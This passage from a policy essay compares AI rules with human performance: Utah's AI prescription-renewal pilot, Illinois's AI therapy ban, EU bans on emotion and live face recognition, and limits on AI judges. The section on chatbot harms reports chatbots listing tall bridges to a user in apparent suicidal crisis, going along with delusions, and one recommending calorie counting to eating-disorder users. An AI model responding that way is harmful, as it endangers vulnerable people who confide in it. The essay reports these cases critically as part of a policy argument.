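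The agreement lists 192 drugs. Some, such as vitamin E and ibuprofen, are sold in any supermarket. Others treat high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, and the original list also included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Controlled substances are off limits, and Doctronic left out injectables.

The pilot has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal after it is sent. From then on, physicians check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. The company has to report how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but the agreement sets no required level for these measures.

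State officials have described the transition only in general terms. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must show consistent safety in the first phase before the second begins, and that the state can cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Utah has been stricter with Legion, a company whose AI renews only psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic has a list of things to measure but no such thresholds, so a regulator will decide whether its results are good enough.

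### The five-month results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, and two agreement rates have circulated since. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave the rate as 97 percent and called the review "very reasonable". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gave it as 91 percent. Both are correct. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the first physician agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other 9 percent, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97 percent figure counts every renewal that either physician approved.

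The percentages are easier to follow as a breakdown of 100 typical requests, rounded to whole numbers:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither physician approved on the information given | 2 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician thought this overcautious | 9 |

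The 91 percent figure is the better guide to how often a single doctor would have made the same decision. The second review, which produced the 97 percent figure, could only raise agreement because it covered only the cases the first physician had doubted. A second physician might also have questioned some of the cases the first had approved. Neither figure would have met the mark Utah set for Legion, although Legion has a narrower list of drugs and the two companies may count agreement differently.

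The first physician and the AI agreed on about 85 requests in 100, counting both kinds of decision. The disagreements are not equally serious, because needlessly sending a patient to a doctor takes some of their time, but renewing a blood thinner they should have stopped taking may cause them to bleed to death. The table's second and third rows matter most for safety and add up to about 6 requests in 100. Even in those rows, a request for more information does not mean that the renewal was wrong.

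The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The company wants to move to fully automated renewals, so its staff are poor judges of whether the AI is ready, and the state has since begun an independent review. State officials told the medical board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Agreement between physicians would be a good human comparator, perhaps the best available. But testing the officials' claim would require two physicians to judge the same ordinary cases independently, and in the five-month results the second physician saw only the disputed ones.

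The sample is small. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so under the agreement the results should cover no more than 250 patients. If the AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of them, there were at most 180 renewals, and a 91 percent agreement rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents and rates the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. By the rule for rare harms that applied to the self-driving cars, 180 renewals without harm would rule out only a harm rate above about one in 60. Even that limit wouldn't apply to the AI by itself, because a physician had approved each renewal. If the second phase went equally well, the total would reach about 900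 renewals, enough to rule out a rate above one in 300, but serious harm from an ordinary refill is surely much rarer than that.

The office admits that it has no robust evidence of benefit yet, since it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and on 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the board argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on the wrong drug for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months he often finds their situation has changed (*Is AI ready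 to take over your prescriptions?*, Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a physician was already reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was operating at the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. Physician review addressed the board's fear only for the current phase, because in later phases prescriptions would reach patients before any physician had looked at them. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

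The board said it wanted to explore ways to use AI safely in medicine, so its objection looks provisional. The American College of Physicians (2026) is harder to classify. In a June letter to the board, it opposed any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe, effective and fair. It argued that agreement with physicians does not establish safety, because an AI can match doctors in most cases and still miss the few that matter. These are demands for better measurement, but the college also wants "appropriate physician oversight" to accompany the evidence, and its general policy is that AI should complement clinicians' judgement and never supplant it. Someone who holds that view would want a physician to sign off even after the AI had passed every test, so the requirement for human oversight is one of principle.

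Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Utah's approach a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he thinks the state should have required data on refills before launch. Doctronic had instead offered a study of diagnosis, in which its own scientists found that it agreed with clinicians in 81 percent of 500 urgent-care consultations. The FDA required the results of the eye trial before anyone could sell the machine, whereas Utah is gathering evidence from patients already using the service.

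The FDA could have demanded the same here, since it oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. But Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which the states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission, and an agency spokesperson said only that it had not authorised any AI chatbots.

### Which doctor the machine has to match

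Critics also wanted the AI to have each patient's full medical record before it renewed a prescription. In a memo of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that doctors often renew prescriptions without the full record. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies refill drugs for patients they have never seen. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record. The office argued that requiring the full record would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary channels don't meet.

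The dispute closely resembles the one over whether to use the average driver or the careful and competent driver as the benchmark. Critics compare the AI with a conscientious physician who knows the patient, while the state compares it with the system patients actually face, in which about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also counts the harm of missed medication, which researchers associate with some 125,000 American deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people also skip drugs because they can't afford them or dislike the side effects.

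The office concedes two weaknesses in its comparison. An emergency doctor without the record can at least examine the patient, which a text chat can't do, and the pilot deals only with long-term illness, where the record matters most. A more basic weakness is that Utah is comparing its AI with a human error rate it hasn't measured. The memo notes that data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody knows how often they renew a drug they should have stopped.

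As a compromise, the office required Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and to record the reason if they decline. The memo also proposed removing flecainide from the list and requiring regular physician visits and current laboratory results for patients on blood thinners. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the memo's assurance that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

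Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office told the company to drop the malpractice waiver and lift the cap for renewals in the pilot. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had complained in a March commentary that the contract was unclear about who is responsible for an injury. She also warned that vendors can change an AI product after people have accepted it, with less scrutiny than it got at first.

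A Microsoft study shows how much the choice of doctors can affect a result. The study, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians, who worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians 36 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the gap was smaller, at 80 percent to 47 percent.

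The physicians in the *Science* study could consult reference materials. An earlier version of the work, posted as *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), reported that physicians barred from search engines and other online medical sources got only 20 percent of the hard cases right. The two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways, but permission to look things up probably explains much of the difference in their scores, and every doctor has that permission in practice.

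The study could have used other comparisons. The journal's cases were hard to diagnose, and the study marked answers against the diagnoses that doctors eventually reached by working together with specialists and pathologists. A hospital team with enough time would therefore have scored far higher than a lone generalist. A patient in a rural county may have no access to such a team, or even to a generalist, so a system that is right 80 percent of the time could be a great improvement for that patient. All of these comparisons are honest, but a regulator has to choose one before seeing the scores, as the FDA did with its targets for the eye test.

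Meanwhile, Utah is expanding its experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the experiment involved four companies (Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI), and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Officials had about 40 more proposals to assess. One of their ideas for a permanent system is to license an AI much as states license doctors. The FDA would evaluate its training, and the AI would then complete a "digital residency" under state supervision.

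### What the Illinois act forbids

Illinois's act rules out that route for therapy. It forbids anyone but licensed professionals to offer or advertise therapy in the state, including through AI on the internet. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or draw up treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval. They may use it for administration and record-keeping, but they must get the client's written consent before recording or transcribing a session for this purpose.

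The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A priest may counsel a grieving parishioner, and a recovering alcoholic may support another, without a licence or evidence that it helps. Lawmakers evidently wanted to control who may offer such conversations as treatment, rather than let only trained clinicians talk to people in distress.

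Nevada had passed a similar ban on chatbots acting as therapists two months earlier, and by one count seven states had followed Illinois by November 2026. Utah again took a more permissive approach. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, makes companies disclose that the user is talking to an AI and restricts what they do with users' data. It also offers a legal defence to companies that meet certain conditions, including testing that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would.

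### Trials of AI therapy

The best-known evidence for AI therapy is a Dartmouth College trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot, a chatbot the team had trained on therapeutic conversations, for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

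After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Effect sizes in the trial, meaning the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores, were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. Researchers usually treat 0.8 as large. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists.

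Comparing Therabot with a waiting list inflates these numbers. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa et al., 2014) pooled trials of treatment for depression and found that people on waiting lists improved less than people who received no treatment, perhaps because those who expect help soon put off helping themselves. The comparison also can't show whether the benefit came from Therabot's method or from regular attention, or how the chatbot performs against a therapist.

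The Dartmouth team also supervised Therabot by reading its messages. The team stepped in 28 times among 106 people in a month or two, 15 times over a participant's safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate the chatbot had written, such as medical advice. The trial therefore supports a supervised chatbot, and Heinz said when the results came out that no generative AI was ready to treat patients entirely on its own.

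One trial did include human therapists. *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) reports a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones, half of whom used a free-standing chatbot called Friend while the other half saw a psychologist. After eight weeks, anxiety had fallen by 30 to 35 percent in the chatbot group and by 45 to 50 percent in the therapy group, depending on the scale. But the therapy group had three hour-long sessions a week, far more than most people in therapy get. The chatbot might have looked much better against a session every fortnight, or against the months that many patients wait for a first appointment.

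### Harms from chatbots

Illinois acted mainly out of fear of harm, and the fear has some basis. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues (2025) sent chatbots messages from imaginary people in crisis. One had lost a job and asked about tall bridges in New York, and several chatbots listed some. Others went along with delusions. Licensed therapists responded appropriately to the same kinds of message 93 percent of the time, well ahead of the commercial therapy chatbots. The models in that study are now at least two generations old, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

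In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight. An earlier randomised trial had found that Tessa reduced concerns about weight and shape, but the version in the trial gave only scripted replies, and the company that ran the chatbot had since added generative features. A good trial result is evidence only about the version tested, which is the same problem that Mello raised about Utah.

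The most serious allegations concern general-purpose chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. Many people in crisis are therefore talking to ChatGPT, but the estimate doesn't show that it made any of them worse, and many may have had nobody else to talk to.

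The Illinois act probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy, and a company can further reduce its legal risk by calling its product a wellness companion. The ban most affects developers who openly claim to treat depression and run trials to prove it. A user who can't use something like Therabot because of the act may instead confide in a chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment.

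### What would end the ban

If the Illinois ban rests on poor evidence, better evidence should end it. The trial that would count would randomly assign patients to a chatbot or to ordinary weekly sessions with licensed therapists, and check whether the chatbot group did nearly as well. If researchers treated a shortfall of a fifth of a standard deviation as negligible, they would need about 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that a chatbot as good as the therapists was within that margin. The total would be around four times the size of the Therabot trial.

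Safety would take much longer to prove. If one patient in a thousand died by suicide each year under human care, researchers would need about 3,000 patient-years without a suicide to be confident that the chatbot was no worse. A trial that excluded suicidal people, to protect them, could not answer the question. Illinois doesn't have to run these studies itself, since other states still allow the product, but it has no procedure for acting on the results. The act has no expiry date and sets no conditions for lifting the ban, so a developer with excellent data could only ask the legislature to change the law.

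Another basis for the ban is licensing. The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems, and Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state's licensing department, said when it took effect that patients deserve "real, qualified professionals". Besides certifying skill, a licence gives patients someone to complain about, obliges the therapist to keep secrets and to act when a patient is in danger, and lets the state remove a bad practitioner. Although a chatbot has no livelihood to lose, the company behind it can lose its permit, pay damages and report its results. This is why Britain holds a company responsible for a self-driving car in place of a driver. If Utah's plan for a digital residency works, Illinois will find it harder to argue that only a human can hold a licence.

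Neither the trial nor the permit would satisfy some opponents of AI therapy. Moore and colleagues argue that the bond between patient and therapist requires human characteristics such as an identity and something at stake. On this view, Therabot's high ratings are irrelevant, because its users felt a bond with something that could not share it. This argument would support banning AI therapy on principle, but it doesn't explain the Illinois act well, because the act also forbids therapy by unlicensed humans, who do have identities and something at stake. It would also be hard to justify imposing this view on a patient who had recovered with a chatbot's help and didn't mind that it had nothing at stake.

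The clause on detecting emotions is harder still to explain by concerns about evidence or licensing. It applies even when a licensed therapist is in charge and wants the software only to supplement their observations, for instance by detecting that a client's speech has slowed since last month. The clause would still forbid such software if it proved more accurate than the therapist's impression.

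## Emotion and face recognition: the European Union's prohibited uses

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member state, forbids emotion-detecting software in workplaces and schools but makes an exception for therapy, where Illinois forbids it. The Act also bans most live face recognition by police. EU lawmakers explained both bans in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasons that precede an EU law's articles. Only some of those reasons depend on how well the software works.

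### Bans and conditions in one law

Article 5 of the Act lists the forbidden uses. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight in the Act's original version. Besides emotion and live face recognition, they include harmful social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build face recognition databases, and using people's biometric data to guess their religion or sexual orientation. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

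A second group of rules covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit and policing. Companies may sell these if they manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records, let people oversee the system and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not use human performance as the benchmark. A hiring tool that judged applicants better than recruiters do could still break the rules for lack of records.

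Some of the bans contain conditions. Article 5 forbids software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile, such as their age, nationality and type of car. But police may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime, according to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. This condition is close to a requirement for human oversight.

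In 2026 the EU delayed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems and added to its list of banned uses. The European Parliament passed the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, most high-risk rules, including those for hiring and policing, move from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys move to August 2028. The original bans have applied since February 2025.

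The delay happened because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were many of the national bodies that would check compliance. A ban can start without either, which gives lawmakers in a hurry a practical reason to prefer one, whether or not it is the better rule.

The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits anyone from selling a system intended for this. A general-purpose image generator breaks the law only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban thus includes a performance standard, but it applies to how well the safeguards block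 the images, because a program that makes more convincing fake nudes does more harm.

### The ban on reading emotions

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no such ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. Under the guidelines, which the Commission published two days after the ban took effect, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and extends to job applicants and school admissions. The table gives examples from the guidelines, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* and the Bundesnetzagentur describe them.

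| Use | Does the emotion ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions by voice | No, but the system is high-risk |
| An employer monitors staff for stress or burnout | Yes, because general well-being is not a medical reason |
| An employer infers emotions from written text | No, because text is not biometric data |
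| A camera detects that a pilot is tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state |

Software may detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that the employee is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, finds it unclear whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings and also infers emotions. In Kaplow's terms, the ban is still partly a standard. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban.

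The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives the lawmakers' two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so the software is unreliable and may discriminate. The second is that employers and schools have power over workers and students, and could use such intrusive software to treat them badly.

### What a face reveals

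The scientific reason closely follows *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. It covered about a thousand studies and found three problems with reading emotions from faces, all of which lawmakers listed in the recital. Reliability is limited, because people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry. Specificity is poor, because people also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. The findings also generalise badly beyond the cultures and situations that researchers have studied most.

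A better camera doesn't solve these problems. Suppose an employee is angry for 5 percent of the working day, scowls for 30 percent of that time, and scowls for 5 percent of the rest of the day for other reasons. Software that detected every scowl would miss 70 percent of the anger, and only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct. In 2021 Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies that compared people's emotions with their facial movements. On average, people who felt an emotion showed the full expected expression about 13 percent of the time and part of it 23 percent of the time.

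Newer AI scores much better on a different task, labeling posed expressions. Benjamin Nelson and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, named the right emotion in about 86 percent of photographs of actors, roughly as well as people do. Software and people both do worse on everyday photographs. In AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, two human annotators agreed on an image's label only about 61 percent of the time. These tests measure whether a machine gives a face the label that people would give it. An employer who wants to know what an employee feels needs a test against the employee's own feelings, which the older studies suggest the face alone often doesn't show.

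### If the software became accurate

The scientific objection, the first reason for the ban, might not last. Software could combine facial expressions with voice, words and heart rate and learn one person's habits over months. Researchers could then check its guesses against what volunteers privately report feeling. If the guesses proved accurate, the objection would no longer hold.

The second reason would get stronger if the software were accurate. A worker can usually hide her anger about a new shift pattern from her manager, and a pupil can usually hide his boredom. Accurate software would reveal these feelings, and neither could easily refuse it, because the employer controls the worker's pay and the school controls the pupil's marks. Someone who accepts this argument would keep the ban even if the software read emotions better than any manager, so to that extent the ban is one of principle.

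Opponents of the ban can argue that managers already guess at people's feelings and act on the guesses. An interviewer who mistakes nerves for dishonesty may reject a good candidate, and accurate software could correct the mistake. But an interviewer watches for an hour and the candidate can dispute the guess, whereas software could watch an employee all day and keep a record. Michel Valstar, who runs the emotion-AI company BlueSkeye, raises a narrower objection that is harder to answer. He complains in Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI* that the ban may catch software that trains doctors to be more empathetic. If only the trainee saw the results, the employer would seem to gain no power over anyone.

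The argument from power would also support a much broader ban. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports criticism that police and migration officers may still use the technology. One example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tried to detect lies in travellers' faces. An asylum seeker facing a border guard has far less power than an employee facing a manager, so lawmakers who cared mainly about power would have banned the technology at the border first. A human-performance benchmark wouldn't protect travellers much either. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people tell truth from lies correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A lie detector could beat that and still misjudge nearly half the people it assessed.

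### The ban on live face recognition

The other ban concerns what the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification in public places. In practice, police put cameras in a street or station, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist. Article 5 forbids this for law enforcement unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces in full:

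- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law to allow them, and any country may set stricter rules. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use they need advance permission from a judge or an independent authority, and the permission must limit the time, the area and the people they are looking for. In an emergency they may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person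 they are looking for, and nobody may use the software's output as the only basis for a decision that harms someone legally.

The three exceptions do not depend on accuracy. Police may use a mediocre system to find a kidnapped child, but they may not use even an almost perfect one to catch shoplifters. Still, lawmakers gave accuracy as one of their reasons for the ban. Recital 32 mentions technical errors that can discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability, and the little time officers have to check a match. It also warns that the cameras may make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining demonstrations.

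### How accurate face recognition is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the standard tests of face recognition algorithms. It gives each algorithm a photograph and a database of about 12 million people's photographs, mostly police mugshots, and counts how often the algorithm fails to find someone who is in the database. The best algorithms failed in 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018, and the leaders have since reached about 0.1 percent. People do far worse with strangers' faces. In a 2014 experiment by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

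When NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The gap varied widely by algorithm, and some of the most accurate ones had hardly any gap in database searches. But buyers don't always get those algorithms, and in 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory found large gaps in software that British police used to search their national database. At one setting, it returned a false match for 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for black people.

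Recognizing faces on a street camera is harder than searching mugshots, because people are moving and not looking at the camera. In 2023 the same laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. It detected 89 percent of the people on a watchlist and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 names, or one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. If 100,000 people walked past and ten of them were wanted, the system would detect about nine. It would also flag about 17 innocent people with the longer list, or about two with the shorter one. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, but at lower settings the system wrongly flagged black people more often.

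### Whether accuracy makes surveillance worse

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, argued in their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* that accurate face recognition is the greater danger, whereas civil liberties groups used to object mainly to its errors. They reasoned that people can move about anonymously largely because identifying everyone costs too much, and that cheap, accurate face recognition removes this protection. It exposes everyone, not only the few people whom an error-prone system would wrongly flag. They therefore want a complete ban.

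Nikolay Glukhin's case shows what they fear. In 2019 he rode the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police correctly identified him from pictures online, apparently with face recognition, and arrested him in the underground a few days later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

The police reply that they search only for people on a list and delete everyone else's data at once. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition and ten false alerts among more than three million faces. Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, though ten cases are too few to prove a bias. The Security Industry Association, an American trade group, points out that leading algorithms are more than 99 percent accurate for black and white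 men and women in NIST's tests. That figure measures how well the algorithms recognise the right person, so it is a poor guide to how often they flag the wrong one.

The disagreement is ultimately about whether people will trust the police to keep the list of crimes short. Evidence that surveillance changes behaviour is mostly indirect. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about American online surveillance, but reading at home is different from walking past a camera. The exceptions in the Act also weaken any claim that scanning a crowd is always wrong, because everyone in the crowd loses the same privacy whether the police want a murderer or a shoplifter. EU lawmakers evidently thought the loss worthwhile to find a murderer. Better software would reduce wrongful stops and catch more suspects, which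 could persuade lawmakers to lengthen the list. It would not restore anyone's anonymity, so a supporter of the ban who cares about anonymity would keep it for ordinary crime however accurate the software became.

### Enforcement and its gaps

Regulators could issue fines for breaking Article 5 from August 2025, six months after the bans took effect, but enforcement depends on national authorities that many governments were slow to set up. The best-known penalties came earlier, under data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls and told it to stop. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition would have protected the bank's employees but not its customers. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face database from the web, €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined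 it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it.

Hungary's government also provided the first big test of the face recognition ban. In March 2025 its parliament restricted Pride marches and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a forbidden march carries a fine, which falls far short of the four-year threshold. The march went ahead in June with a huge crowd, and the police later said they would not penalise those who took part. A court might not have found a breach, because the ban covers only live identification, including short delays. Software that searches recorded footage days later is classed as high-risk instead. The conditions for such searches, including permission from a judge or another authority, don't apply until December 2027. Until then, protesters whom the police identify from recorded footage have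 to rely on older privacy law.

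## Machine judges: a ban that disregards performance

In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court banned AI from deciding cases and said that no technical progress would change this. By contrast, supporters of most AI bans leave it unclear whether they would keep the bans if machines outperformed people. That question has since become practical, as language models applied the law more consistently than American federal judges did in experiments published in 2026.

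### The Chinese rule

China's Supreme People's Court set out the ban in paragraph 5 of its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a policy for courts throughout the country. In the official English text, AI may not take the judge's place "in any case, disregarding technology advancement". The Chinese original is clearer, and means that AI must not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI's results can serve only as a reference, judges may refuse its help, and whoever makes a decision is responsible for it. The court deals with bias and reliability under other principles, so the ban doesn't depend on them.

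Zhang Jun, the court's president, restated the rule to the national legislature in March 2026. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to keep an "assistive" role and said that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

The same opinion also directs courts to use AI to review evidence, find similar cases, draft documents and warn when a ruling departs from the usual standard. In Shenzhen, which introduced AI-assisted trials in 2023, the system has cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, according to China Daily (2025). In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) call this kind of arrangement "simulated judgments", in which a language model helps to write the opinion and the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it.

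A busy judge who receives a finished draft, and knows that software flags unusual rulings, has good reason to sign it. The opinion includes no way to detect a judge who signs everything, and most absolute bans on AI have the same gap. Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government describes training on AI in Chinese criminal justice as neither mandatory nor systematic. A person is legally the judge in China, but it is harder to know how much of the judging that person does.

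### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, contains a weaker rule that applies well beyond courts. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. A lender whose software never misjudged a borrower would still have to comply. Unlike China's rule, however, the article has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if the person explicitly consents or if a contract makes it necessary, and in both cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A national or EU law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

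The word "solely" could have made Article 22 easy to avoid, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, had supplied a score on a person who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise have no way to get the score explained, since the lender couldn't explain it and the agency wouldn't have to. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

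In February 2025 the court added a duty to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

Under the SCHUFA test, a judge who routinely signed a machine's drafts might be issuing automated decisions. The ruling concerned a private contract, so it is unclear whether the court would extend it that far. The EU's AI Act classes software that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk but legal, and under its recitals the final decision must remain human. Some recent rules go further. A law that Italy passed in September 2025 reserves every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence for magistrates. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, forbade the state's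 district judges to use AI to reach findings or judgments under any circumstances. Like the Chinese court, Italy and Kerala set no level of accuracy that would lift the restriction.

### The bail study

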